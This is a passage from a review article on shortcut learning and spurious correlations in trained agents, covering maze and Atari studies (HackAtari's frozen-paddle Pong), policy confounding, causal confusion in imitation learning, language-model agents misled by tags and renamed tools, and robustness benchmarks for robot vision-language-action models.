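*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), a larger maze study, found more of a pattern in such choices. The researchers trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape. Twelve trained on a single goal, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then another. They then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects, which made 276 test environments. Most of these contained objects the agent had never been trained to reach.

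The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A model that gave each object one score per agent, and predicted that the agent would choose the higher-scoring object, was right for about 90% of pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape tended to matter more than colour, the opposite of Langosco's result. The agents also kept preferences learned for the first goal after training on the second, even for features the second goal lacked.

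Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model in which an object's value is a weighted sum of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until the total reaches a fixed level, and features that the network picks up more easily receive more of the increase. If an agent trains first on a red cross and then on a black one, the cross shape is already valuable, so the total starts near that level and the colour black gains little value. The agents' behaviour matched this account, which resembles the two-weight example, where learning stopped once the two weights added up to k.

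The model, fitted only to agents with a single goal, also predicted the choices of agents trained on two goals in sequence. Brown and Young used one seed for each training history, which is reasonable for finding trends across many histories. But given the outliers among the 512 agents, chance may have strongly affected the behaviour of any single agent.

### The Pong agent and its opponent's paddle

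In these experiments, the researchers arranged the correlations themselves or used objects they had designed. The correlation in the Atari game Pong comes from how the game's programmers designed the computer opponent. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe what happens when that link breaks. Their tool, HackAtari, alters a game's memory while the game runs. In a version called LazyEnemy, it keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous height while the ball is moving towards the agent, so the paddle stays still until the agent returns the ball. The ball moves as before, and the opponent should be no harder to beat.

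Agents that had mastered ordinary Pong could no longer return the ball reliably. The same group had earlier found that hiding the opponent also lowered performance. The group concluded that the agents had been estimating the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, even though the ball was visible. This applied both to neural networks that receive the screen image and to symbolic agents that receive a description of the objects on it.

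Testing the agents in the original game did not reveal this. A poster by Delfosse and colleagues lists a perfect score, consistent actions and "intuitive explanation maps" as results of testing in the training environment. These saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a good player should watch.

As with the Sonic timer, the map does not show what the agent uses the opponent's paddle for. An agent that aimed its shots away from the opponent would also need to know where that paddle was, and could produce the same map. The bright patch on the timer looked suspicious, but the Pong map matched what people expected to see. The Atari paper therefore argues that only altering the game can expose such a shortcut explicitly.

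### Games that people find no harder

HackAtari contains more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Most of them remove or simplify something:

- In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, and the variation stops all the cars.
- In Kangaroo, the monkeys and coconuts that kill the player disappear.
- In Frostbite, the floating ice blocks line up and stay still.
- In Space Invaders, the player's shields move 1 or 3 pixels to the right, which people often fail to notice.

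Earlier researchers had tested agents on harder versions of the games, where people would lose points too, so a lower score could simply reflect the added difficulty. Delfosse and colleagues made the games easier instead. If people then do as well as before and agents do worse, added difficulty is no longer a good explanation.

The researchers tested several kinds of agent on 17 games. The only public version of the paper, dated May 2025, gives the number of variations as 30 in the main text but 32 in a figure caption and an appendix table. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, about 39 days of continuous play at the console's usual speed. The researchers measured every score relative to random play in the same version of the game, to limit the effect of points becoming easier or harder to get in general.

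Every kind of agent did clearly worse on the variations overall. IMPALA, which has a deeper network, still performed above expert human level on average. SCoBots, which work from objects rather than pixels, had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. The paper concludes that changing an agent's architecture affects its robustness more than changing its learning algorithm, which agrees with the large differences between networks in Song's experiments.

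The human study covered 15 games, with one variation of each. People recruited online practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place, 134 in another and 160 in an appendix, so each game had only about 9 to 11 players.

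People largely maintained their scores in the altered games. IMPALA's performance fell by more than 50% in 10 of the 15. Performance fell less for object-based agents, but they still adapted less well than people.

The comparison favours people in some respects. Delfosse and colleagues chose variations on which most agents had already done badly, so the 10 out of 15 is a poor estimate of how often IMPALA would fail on a variation picked at random. The participants always played the altered game last, when they had the most practice, and they could keep learning during those 15 minutes, whereas the agents had stopped learning. People also knew before they played what a road is and that parked cars are harmless. The results still support the conclusion that the altered games are easy for people, but the study did not compare how people and agents learn from the same experience.

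### Unfamiliar input or a shortcut

It is harder to tell why the agents' performance fell. Delfosse and colleagues argue that a drop in performance on a simplified task reveals flawed reasoning, and they present their results as evidence that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The human study rules out one other explanation, that the games had become harder. But an unfamiliar picture can disrupt an agent without making the task harder for a person, as the purple background in KAGE-Bench probably did.

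Several HackAtari variations raise this doubt. Delfosse and Blüml report that agents fail simple tasks such as crossing a road without moving cars. An agent that had correctly learned to wait while a car is close might wait forever beside a parked one. This would be an inability to recover, as in Ghosh's maze. A new maze layout in Ms. Pac-Man could reveal that an agent had memorised the old one. Failure on variations like these doesn't show, without further evidence, that the agent was following a particular cue.

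All of these could count as shortcuts under the paper's description of shortcut learning as "selecting the right actions for the wrong reasons". An agent that had understood Space Invaders would not be affected if a shield moved by one pixel. This use of the word is fair, but it is broader than the claim about spurious correlations requires, because it covers memorisation and distraction as well as reliance on a cue.

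In a follow-up, *JAXtari*, the same group (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt over 45 Atari games from scratch so that others can edit the rules directly. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the originals, using three seeds each, and tested them on altered versions. Scores fell in most cases, and on several games, swapping the images of objects without changing the play was enough to lower them. The researchers are more cautious here than in their earlier work, acknowledging among the limitations that some modifications may change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy. They recommend reporting different kinds of change separately.

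They also treat the size of the changes, regardless of direction, as a sign of consistent collapse because it stays well above zero. This is weak evidence on its own, since random variation in scores would also keep an absolute measure above zero. The drop in the signed measure is more informative. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses altered games, testing on HackAtari variants of 13 games whether new ways of describing objects help agents to generalise.

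Comparing pixel-based agents with symbolic agents, which receive a list of objects, partly controls for the unfamiliar appearance of a changed screen. Changing an object's colour should make little difference to an agent that receives only its position. If symbolic agents lose less performance than pixel-based agents, some of the pixel-based agents' losses probably come from the unfamiliar appearance. In Pong, however, the shortcut is also available to symbolic agents, because the list of objects still includes the opponent's paddle, and they relied on the paddle too.

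Another control is to change the image by the same amount in a place that should not matter. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such a test in Breakout, where the player uses a ball to knock out bricks. The researchers recoloured the bricks in one condition and the score display and the wall above the bricks in the other, changing a similar number of pixels in each. If an agent did much worse under one change than the other, the amount of unfamiliar input could not be the whole reason.

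The best way to separate the two explanations is to avoid unfamiliar input as far as possible. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), which concerns robots that follow spoken or written instructions, defines a crossed test that does this. In training, task A always comes with cue A and task B with cue B. In the test, the researchers ask for task A with cue B present, and for task B with cue A present. The agent has seen every task and cue before, so only the combinations are new. The researchers then count how often it attempts the task that was paired with the cue in training, which is like recording which door the agent chooses in the four-door rooms.

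Counting failures alone can mislead even in a crossed test, because the count doesn't show why the model failed. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports one robot model that never succeeded when the link between task and camera angle was reversed. Its "shortcut degree", which measures how far the model carried out the task associated with the camera angle, was 0.65, so some of its failures seem to have had a cause other than reliance on the camera angle.

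By this standard, the coin experiment is strong evidence that the agents relied on a cue, because they went where the cue predicted and the invisible coin provided a baseline for how often they would reach a coin by accident. The colour experiments are also good evidence, since the agents clearly chose between two objects and reached the chosen one quickly. Most of the HackAtari results are only scores, so they show that agents are fragile but not why.

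Pong falls in between, because LazyEnemy changes the one feature that the researchers suspected and leaves the ball fully visible, but it can also pair a low opposing paddle with a high ball coming towards the agent, which the agent would rarely have seen in training. Measuring the height of the agent's own paddle as the ball arrives would be more decisive. If the agent infers the ball's position from the opponent's paddle, its own paddle should end up near the height that the opponent's frozen paddle would normally indicate, and moving the frozen paddle up or down should move the agent's paddle in the same direction.

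## Correlations created by the agent's or the demonstrator's own behaviour

In Pong, agents came to rely on the opponent's paddle, which the programmers had made follow the ball. An agent can also create a correlation itself by always taking the same route. It can then use a clock to decide when to turn, and it can infer what it did earlier from its current position instead of remembering it. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek call this policy confounding. The policy is the hidden common cause of both the agent's earlier actions and its current position.

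### The Frozen T-Maze

The paper's main example is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. The agent sees a green or purple signal in the starting cell, and after that it observes only its location. Its input includes recent observations, however, so it can remember the signal. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the goal that matches the signal, loses 1 point for reaching the other, and loses 0.1 points for every step.

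Early in training the agent wanders, so it may be in any cell after either signal and must remember the colour to know which goal to choose. Later it settles on two short routes, going up at the start after a green signal and down after a purple one. If the routes share no cells, the agent is on the upper route only when the signal was green. A policy that remembers the colour and a policy that forgets it after the first move then take the same actions and earn the same reward. This is the same ambiguity as in the two-weight example, except that the agent's own choices, rather than the training levels, make the two inputs agree.

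For the formal definition, let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the policy uses, such as the location. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state s and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

The left side is the reward for action a in the states with value Φ(s) that the agent reaches by following π. The "do" stands for an intervention that places the agent in a state directly, so the right side covers every state with that value, including states that π never visits. At the green goal, the left side is +1 because an agent on its usual route arrives there only after a green signal, whereas the right side may be +1 or −1, depending on the signal. A mismatch in the probabilities of what happens next also counts as confounding.

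To test for the effect, the researchers trained agents with PPO in the ordinary maze and evaluated them in a version with ice in the middle that slides the agent from one route to the other. Averaged over ten random seeds, reward in the icy maze first rose with training reward, then fell as the agents committed to their routes, while training reward stayed high. The paper plots these rewards but gives no exact figure for the fall.

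The researchers also checked whether the agents had stopped using the signal. They gave the policy the same recent observations twice, changing only the remembered colour, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the colour strongly affected the agent's choice in the top right cell. By 100,000 steps it had no effect there, although its effect in the starting cell was stronger than ever. The agents had learned to use the right feature in the top right cell, and further training made them stop.

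### Which training choices helped

DQN is an off-policy method, so unlike PPO it also trains on stored experience from earlier versions of the policy, which took other routes. In the icy maze and two other small environments, DQN agents that stored the last 100,000 steps kept performing optimally long after they had settled on a route. When they stored only the last 10,000, their reward in the icy maze fell too, because recent, nearly identical episodes had replaced the varied early ones.

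More exploration also helped. DQN agents with the small memory recovered if they kept taking a random action 10% of the time instead of phasing exploration out. For PPO, replacing the agent's action with a random one 20% of the time during training prevented the decline in the icy maze. It also helped in Diversion, where the agent can see its row and column but learns to ignore the row because it always stays in the top row.

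It did not help in Key2Door, a corridor with a key near the start and a door at the far end. An agent that always fetches the key first can infer from being near the door that it has the key. In the test, it starts near the door without the key and tries to open the door anyway.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives figures for a version of this corridor that suggest why noise was not enough. In this version, the agent can see whether it has the key, so it does not need to remember. The table describes the cell beside the door for an agent whose policy uses only its location. The advantage, shown in the last two columns, is how much better an action turns out than the agent's average result from that location.

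| Chance of taking the best action | Visits with the key | Advantage of moving to the door with the key | Advantage of moving to the door without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Even an agent that moves at random has the key on 83% of its visits to this cell, because it starts close to the key and far from the door. An otherwise perfect agent that acts at random 20% of the time still makes the best move about 90% of the time, since half of its random moves are right by chance. It would arrive without the key about once in a thousand visits, so it would get very little evidence that the key matters.

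Suau argues that the choice of training signal can compensate for this imbalance. Some training methods reinforce an action in proportion to the total reward that follows it. In this cell, that reward is 1 with the key and 0 without it, however rare visits without the key become. A batch full of successful visits therefore keeps strengthening the habit of moving to the door. If the method uses the advantage instead, another success has almost no effect once successes are common, but a rare failure has a large one. With unlimited data, the two signals would give the same average update, so the difference matters only because real batches are small and may contain no visits without the key.

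In all three environments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well off their usual routes, and those trained on total reward did badly. PPO normally uses advantages, yet it failed in the earlier paper. Suau suspected the cause was a common implementation step that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which would make the tiny values large again. When Suau's agents used this step in Key2Door, they did badly in the test.

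The agents trained on advantages also kept taking more varied routes through the Frozen T-Maze, so some of the benefit may have come from that variety of experience. These environments were all designed to expose policy confounding, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex ones. The experiments show that an agent can lose a correct rule without any planted cue, but not how often this happens in larger tasks.

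### The brake light

In imitation learning, the correlation comes from the demonstrator's behaviour. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, uses no reward. Researchers record an expert performing a task and train a network to predict the expert's actions from what the expert could see.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the driver brakes for a pedestrian, the light comes on, and the driver keeps braking for many more video frames. The light therefore predicts braking in every frame except the first. A network can achieve a very low error by learning to brake when the light is on. When that network drives, the light is off as a pedestrian appears, so the car does not brake, and because it does not brake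 the light stays off. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to learn from the pedestrian instead.

The paper's experiments have the same structure as the brake light thought experiment. The researchers trained imitators on MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and on the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One group of imitators also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number or a symbol drawn on the screen. The other group received random noise in place of the number, or the normal screen. Both groups used the same recordings and network design.

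All the imitators predicted the expert's actions in held-out recordings with almost no error. As the number of recordings grew, the imitators without the extra cue approached the expert's reward. Those with the cue needed many more recordings to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the imitators with the cue predicted the expert's actions in held-out recordings better than those without it, but earned less reward.

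De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from a driving study by Dequan Wang and colleagues, set in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The results compare a policy that received the car's past positions with one that did not.

| Input | Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
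| Without past positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information predicted the recorded driver's actions better but drove worse. The number of collisions varied so much that the difference in collisions is weak evidence by itself, but the other driving measures also showed worse driving. De Haan and colleagues read the results as strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic settings. The results fit that explanation, but nobody changed the apparent past positions to see whether the car's behaviour followed them. Unfamiliar histories might also have disrupted the policy once it drifted away from the recorded routes.

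### Finding the cause by intervention

Analysing the recordings more carefully may not identify the misleading input. In MountainCar, the previous action shared more information with the expert's next action (0.654 bits) than one of the two real causes did (0.377 bits). A standard statistical test of what each input adds once the past is known found that each added almost nothing, because the past already determined the real causes too.

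De Haan and colleagues therefore let the learner experiment. They trained one network to imitate the expert with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it could act on any subset. They then ran it in the environment with different subsets visible, recorded the total reward for each episode, and used linear regression to estimate which inputs helped. In MountainCar and Hopper, this method identified the true causes and nearly closed the gap in reward after tens of episodes.

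For the Atari games, the researchers had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered performance somewhat. With compressed screens, the method matched the imitators without the extra cue in Pong and UpNDown and did better than the confused imitators in Enduro. The method needs inputs that separate the causes from the cue. When the researchers mixed the three MountainCar inputs, reward fell from −137 to −145.

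In an alternative version, the expert chose what to do in situations where policies using different inputs disagreed. This worked in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a method that needs neither rewards nor further answers from the expert. The method varies the starting state to find misleading inputs, then hides them. It worked on two simple control tasks.

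The imitator needs practice in the environment because its own actions break the correlation that the expert's behaviour created. In policy confounding, by contrast, the agent's own actions maintain the correlation during practice, so its reward can stay perfect until something forces it off its usual route.

### Policies that copy their last action

An imitator can often infer the expert's previous action by comparing two successive observations, even without a brake light or a symbol that shows it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting failure the copycat problem. Suppose a driver waits at a red light and then moves off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts every step correctly except the one where the driver switches from brake to throttle. When that policy drives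 the car itself, it keeps braking and never moves off.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports this behaviour in a realistic driving simulator and calls it the "inertia problem". Stopped cars nearly always stay stopped in the training data, because most frames from a wait at a traffic light are followed by more waiting.

Wen and colleagues measured how much imitators copied their earlier actions in six simulated control tasks where the policy saw joint positions at two successive moments. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. Its error was about 8 times smaller for the imitator than for the expert in Hopper, and about 38 times smaller in Humanoid, so the imitators' behaviour was much more repetitive. Some half-cheetah imitators never started moving. Copying limited the benefit of the second observation, but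 adding it still raised average reward in five of the six tasks, because a single observation does not show speed. In the half-cheetah task, reward rose from −38 to 820, compared with 1,336 for the expert.

Newer robot policies may instead depend too little on their past actions. Many are diffusion policies, which refine random noise into a sequence of actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a similar test and found that older policies still copied their past actions too much. In diffusion policies, by their measure, the link between successive actions was 10 to 100 times weaker than in the expert's behaviour.

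Diffusion policies can still fail when they receive a long history. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, tested a two-armed robot on four tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers without reopening them. Average success was 14.4% when the policy received only the current observation and 12.8% when it also received a plain history of past observations. Success rose to 53.6% when a separate model picked out a few key moments for the policy to use. When moving marshmallows, the policy with plain history sometimes made the releasing motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

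Mark and colleagues blame spurious correlations, which arise because demonstrations cover only a tiny share of possible histories. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, dispute how general the problem is. They trained nearly 200 policies and found that plain history often worked well with enough data and a suitable network. Diffusion transformers, a common design, largely failed with long histories, and Mark and colleagues used a network of this type. With a different network and 100 demonstrations, Agarwal and colleagues achieved a high success rate on a version of the marshmallow task. They note that differences in the robot and its surroundings could also explain the better result.

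When Agarwal and colleagues' long-history policies did fail, they usually failed at handling the object, not at remembering what to do. The researchers suspect ordinary overfitting, made worse as the robot drifts from the demonstrations, and say nobody has yet rigorously established how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies. *Workspace Models* (2026) still lists causal confusion and copying among the risks of long histories, but a robot that does worse with more history is not necessarily copying its own past actions.

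### Why held-out levels can miss these failures

Suppose a generator produced thousands of Key2Door corridors with different lengths and colours, always with the key near the start. An agent that takes being near the door as proof that it has the key would still succeed in every unseen corridor, because it would always fetch the key first, and its generalisation gap would be zero. New levels would reveal the error only if the agent reached the door without the key in some of them.

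Held-out recordings are no better than training recordings for testing an imitator, because the same expert produced both. Prediction error on held-out recordings can even rank a worse policy above a better one. Wen and colleagues trained a Hopper policy to discard information about the previous action that it didn't need for choosing the next one. Its error in predicting the expert's actions on test data was about ten times that of an ordinary imitator, but it earned an average reward of 683, compared with the ordinary imitator's 293.

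Mark and colleagues found a similar reversal when they trained a policy to count the buttons it had pressed while entering a password. The extra training made its count more accurate on unseen expert demonstrations. But when the policy acted for itself, the count's accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

A basic test of an imitator is therefore to let it act. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has already acted for itself during training, so the experimenter also has to move it off its usual path. *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) does this by starting an agent from states that other trained agents have reached. According to *Bad Habits*, well-trained agents in simulated bodies did badly from such states. Sticky actions are often too weak a disturbance for this test, as they were in the random mazes.

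An agent that fails after being moved may do so only because the new situation is unfamiliar, so the experimenter should also change only the suspected cue, or only the fact it stands for, as the researchers did when they swapped the remembered colour in the maze. For the car, the tests would be a pedestrian with the brake light off and an empty road with the light on. A policy that relies on the light would drive on in the first case and brake in the second.

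## Evidence from language-model agents and robots

The small networks in the maze and Atari studies started with random weights. A language model is trained on a great deal of text before it is trained to act, so it should already contain the information that a web search is a poor way to do algebra. Large pretrained networks that control robots can likewise recognise a bottle before they learn to pick one up. This knowledge might protect such systems from spurious cues. Researchers tested that in 2025 and 2026 by changing the tags, tool names, instructions and camera positions used in training.

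### A tag that triggers web searches

The clearest test with RL is *Spurious Tool Use*, which trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on 500 factual and 500 mathematical questions. The agent could search the web or run Python code. It earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, regardless of how it reached that answer.

In each training run, the researchers attached one irrelevant tag to every question of one kind. Three of the tags suggested searching: a line resembling a web index's source label, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between markers, a format common in search-based systems. Three others, such as the header of a Python notebook, suggested programming.

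Suppose a question x_c comes with a tag a, and the agent's policy is π. The paper defines a spurious correlation by two conditions. The tag must make the agent much more likely to choose some tool T_s,

π(T_s | x_c, a) ≫ π(T_s | x_c)

and that tool must give no better chance of earning the reward R than the alternatives:

P(R = 1 | x_c, T_s) ≤ P(R = 1 | x_c, T ≠ T_s)

To measure the tag's effect, the researchers gave the agent each test question twice, with and without the tag, and compared how often it used the tool. The table shows the results for agents that had seen a search-like tag on the factual questions. The test questions are all math problems, from GSM8K (school word problems) and DeepMath (harder ones), so searching should not help, though it need not do any harm.

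| Tag | Test set | Search rate with / without tag (%) | Accuracy with / without tag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | GSM8K | 40.1 / 0.9 | 83.0 / 84.4 |
| Web index | DeepMath | 22.6 / 2.7 | 53.4 / 54.0 |
| Reference | GSM8K | 21.3 / 1.2 | 86.4 / 89.2 |
| Reference | DeepMath | 9.5 / 1.8 | 56.4 / 57.8 |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 9.5 / 0.0 | 81.6 / 93.4 |
| Answer format | DeepMath | 23.4 / 1.7 | 48.8 / 57.4 |

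The web-index tag raised needless searches by 39.2 percentage points on GSM8K and 19.9 on DeepMath. Tags raised them by at most 1.8 points in agents trained without tags, so the behavior came from training on tagged questions.

But the web-index tag lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on DeepMath. An agent can search, ignore the results and still solve the problem, so a reward for the final answer does little to discourage searching. Anyone who checked only the answers would probably have missed the shortcut.

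The answer-format tag lowered accuracy more, but extra searches cannot explain the whole drop. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 11.8 points while searches rose by 9.5, so even if every extra search led to a mistake, some answers must have gone wrong for another reason. On DeepMath, the same tag lowered the original model's accuracy by 3.6 points before any of this training, and lowered the accuracy of an agent trained without tags by 5.2 points. That accounts for a good part of the 8.6-point fall.

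### When the agent learned the shortcut

The programming tags had much less effect when the researchers attached them to mathematical questions. They then swapped the pairings, putting programming tags on factual questions and search tags on mathematical ones. The table gives the range of changes in needless tool use across three tags and two test sets.

| Tags | On factual training questions: extra searches in mathematics | On mathematical training questions: extra Python calls in factual questions |
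|---|---|---|
| Search-like | +7.7 to +39.2 points | −1.2 to +2.2 points |
| Programming-like | 0.0 to +3.5 points | −0.3 to +5.2 points |

Even the 5.2-point increase probably does not come from a learned shortcut, because an agent trained without tags showed a 4.1-point increase in the same test. Large effects appeared only when a search-like tag accompanied questions that the agent had learned to answer by searching.

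The researchers attribute this pattern to two factors, competence with the tool and a match between the tag's meaning and the tool. They warn that agents may become more prone to shortcuts as they become more capable. The evidence that competence matters is a single comparison between two tools, which improvement during training would explain equally well. The original model answered 25.4% of the factual questions correctly, and training without tags raised this to 55.2%. In mathematics, its accuracy on DeepMath started at 58.2% and ended at 56.4%. The agent was not bad at mathematics, but training did not improve it, so there may have been no newly successful behavior for a tag to trigger.

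The researchers also varied how reliably the answer-format tag coincided with searching. When 80% of the tagged training questions called for a search, the tag still added 11.7 points of needless searching on DeepMath, compared with 21.7 at 100%. At 70% the effect was zero. They ran training only once at each setting, so the threshold could differ in another run.

In the coin experiment, exceptions in only 2% of levels removed about two-thirds of the errors, perhaps because the agent lost its reward if it ran past a coin but usually lost nothing by searching needlessly.

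The paper's remedy is to penalize needless searches during training. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, read the question and each tool call and judged whether a competent model could have answered without the tool. Each unnecessary call reduced the agent's reward by 0.5, so two of them cancelled the reward for a correct answer. After this training, the tags changed the search rate by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on tagged GSM8K questions rose from 82–86% to about 92%.

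These scores are all for mathematics, where an agent loses nothing by never searching, so an agent that had learned to avoid searching on any task would score just as well. A test on factual questions would show whether the penalised agents still searched when they needed to.

### Renamed tools

Many language-model agents learn by imitating recordings of a stronger model using a set of tools. Each tool always has the same name in these recordings, so an agent can learn to call a tool by name without using its description.

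*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by renaming the available actions in 16 text environments without changing the tasks, the effects of the actions or the detailed descriptions. One version used synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and another used meaningless symbols. The table shows some of the scores, including the largest drops.

| Agent | Environment | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
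|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-14b, after imitation | WebShop, an online shop | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | WebShop | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | WebShop | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM-70b, after imitation | Database queries | 42.0 | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-14b, before imitation | SciWorld, science experiments | 54.6 | 51.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-14b, after imitation | SciWorld | 81.2 | 65.5 | 54.5 |

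Models without this training mostly kept their scores, so the new names had not made the tasks harder in general. GPT-5-mini was an exception in WebShop, where it failed with symbols. The trained Qwen3-14b lost 16 to 27 points in SciWorld but still scored higher than before training, so it had learned something useful as well as the names.

The agents' mistakes are better evidence than the scores. In WebShop, one agent kept trying to click after the environment had told it that only "find" and "press" were valid. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, another kept using "go to" instead of "navigate to" despite repeated error messages. Like the lamp-follower, these trained agents kept doing what had worked in training, whereas untrained agents almost never used the old names.

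Gu and colleagues also offered the agents both names for the same action and measured their preference for the old one as a ratio, where 1 means no preference. In ALFWorld, the ratio was 15.5 for the smaller AgentLM model they tested and 0.96 for GPT-3.5. But in WebShop, where renaming had hurt performance most, the trained agents' ratios were 1.00 and 0.93. These agents could apparently use either name when offered both, so a simple preference for old names does not explain their sharp drop in performance there.

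### Imitation and RL on the same tools

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by imitation and by RL. The tasks used 12 tools for looking up places, telephone numbers and ticket prices. To test the trained models, they kept a familiar tool's name but changed its description to forbid its former use, and added a new tool for that use.

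The researchers ran this test on three tools in turn. The imitation-trained agent's accuracy fell from about 82% to between 41% and 57%, and its rate of calls to the forbidden tool ranged from 8% to 23%. The RL agent's accuracy fell from about 91% to between 64% and 74%, and its rate of forbidden calls ranged from 0.1% to 6%. When the researchers replaced a tool's name with a random identifier, the RL agent's accuracy stayed between 79% and 91%, while the imitation-trained agent's fell to between 60% and 68%.

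Names therefore misled the imitator more than the RL agent. There is little evidence that the old name caused the RL agent's accuracy to fall. In the map-search trap, the agent almost never called the forbidden tool, yet its accuracy still dropped by 18 points. The original model also called forbidden tools 2% to 8% of the time, so RL had not clearly made these calls more frequent.

### Robots that reach for a missing bottle

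LIBERO is a standard set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Its leading systems have been vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Most learn the tasks by imitating demonstrations. The best models complete well over 90% of the tasks, but the standard test repeats the training tasks and shifts the objects so slightly that people cannot see the difference.

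*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the tasks more noticeably. Models that had scored above 90% fell to nearly zero when the objects' positions or the goal changed. π0.5, a newer model, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects, while OpenVLA and π0 both scored zero.

When asked to pick up a bottle of salad dressing, a robot reached for where the bottle usually stood even after the researchers had removed it. When they put a can of soup there, the robot took the soup. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. These are selected examples without success rates, but they show the robot going to the bottle's usual position, just as the coin agent ran to the end of the level.

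*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the models under five of the changes.

| Model | Original | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Object layout | Instruction wording | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
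| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 71.8 | 80.0 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 90.4 |

When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success rate on the tasks about picking out objects hardly changed. The model also did fairly well with reworded instructions, but this may not mean that it understood them. Success without an instruction is possible only if the task can be identified from the scene. The instruction and the scene are then like the two equal numbers in the two-weight example, and training does not require the model to use the instruction.

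The researchers then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task because the scene had become a cue for it. Distraction is not a good explanation, since the scene was familiar.

### Moved cameras and worn hardware

Failures after a camera change are harder to interpret. If the camera never moves during training, each point in the image always corresponds to the same point on the table, and a model can learn to turn image positions directly into movements. Moving the camera breaks that relation, but it also makes the whole image unfamiliar, and either could explain the low scores. OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% with an additional camera on the robot's wrist and 16.8% without one, probably because the wrist view changes less.

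Smaller changes produce a more gradual decline. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's hardware and setup, such as the camera mounts, calibration and gripper wear. Average success across eight models fell from 93.2% to 91.4% at the mildest of five levels of change, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the most severe.

Cui and colleagues found that one fault, noise in the arm position reported to the models, had no effect on success, which stayed at 93.1%. The models had apparently learned to locate the arm by sight and ignore the reported position, much as the MuJoCo agents had ignored their camera images.

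Training on varied images helped only where the variation was relevant. When the camera moved, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on changed scenes and camera views had an average success rate of 78.7%, compared with 59.0% for the standard version. When miscalibration made the arm move in slightly the wrong direction, both versions succeeded about 67% of the time.

### Why a million demonstrations may not be enough

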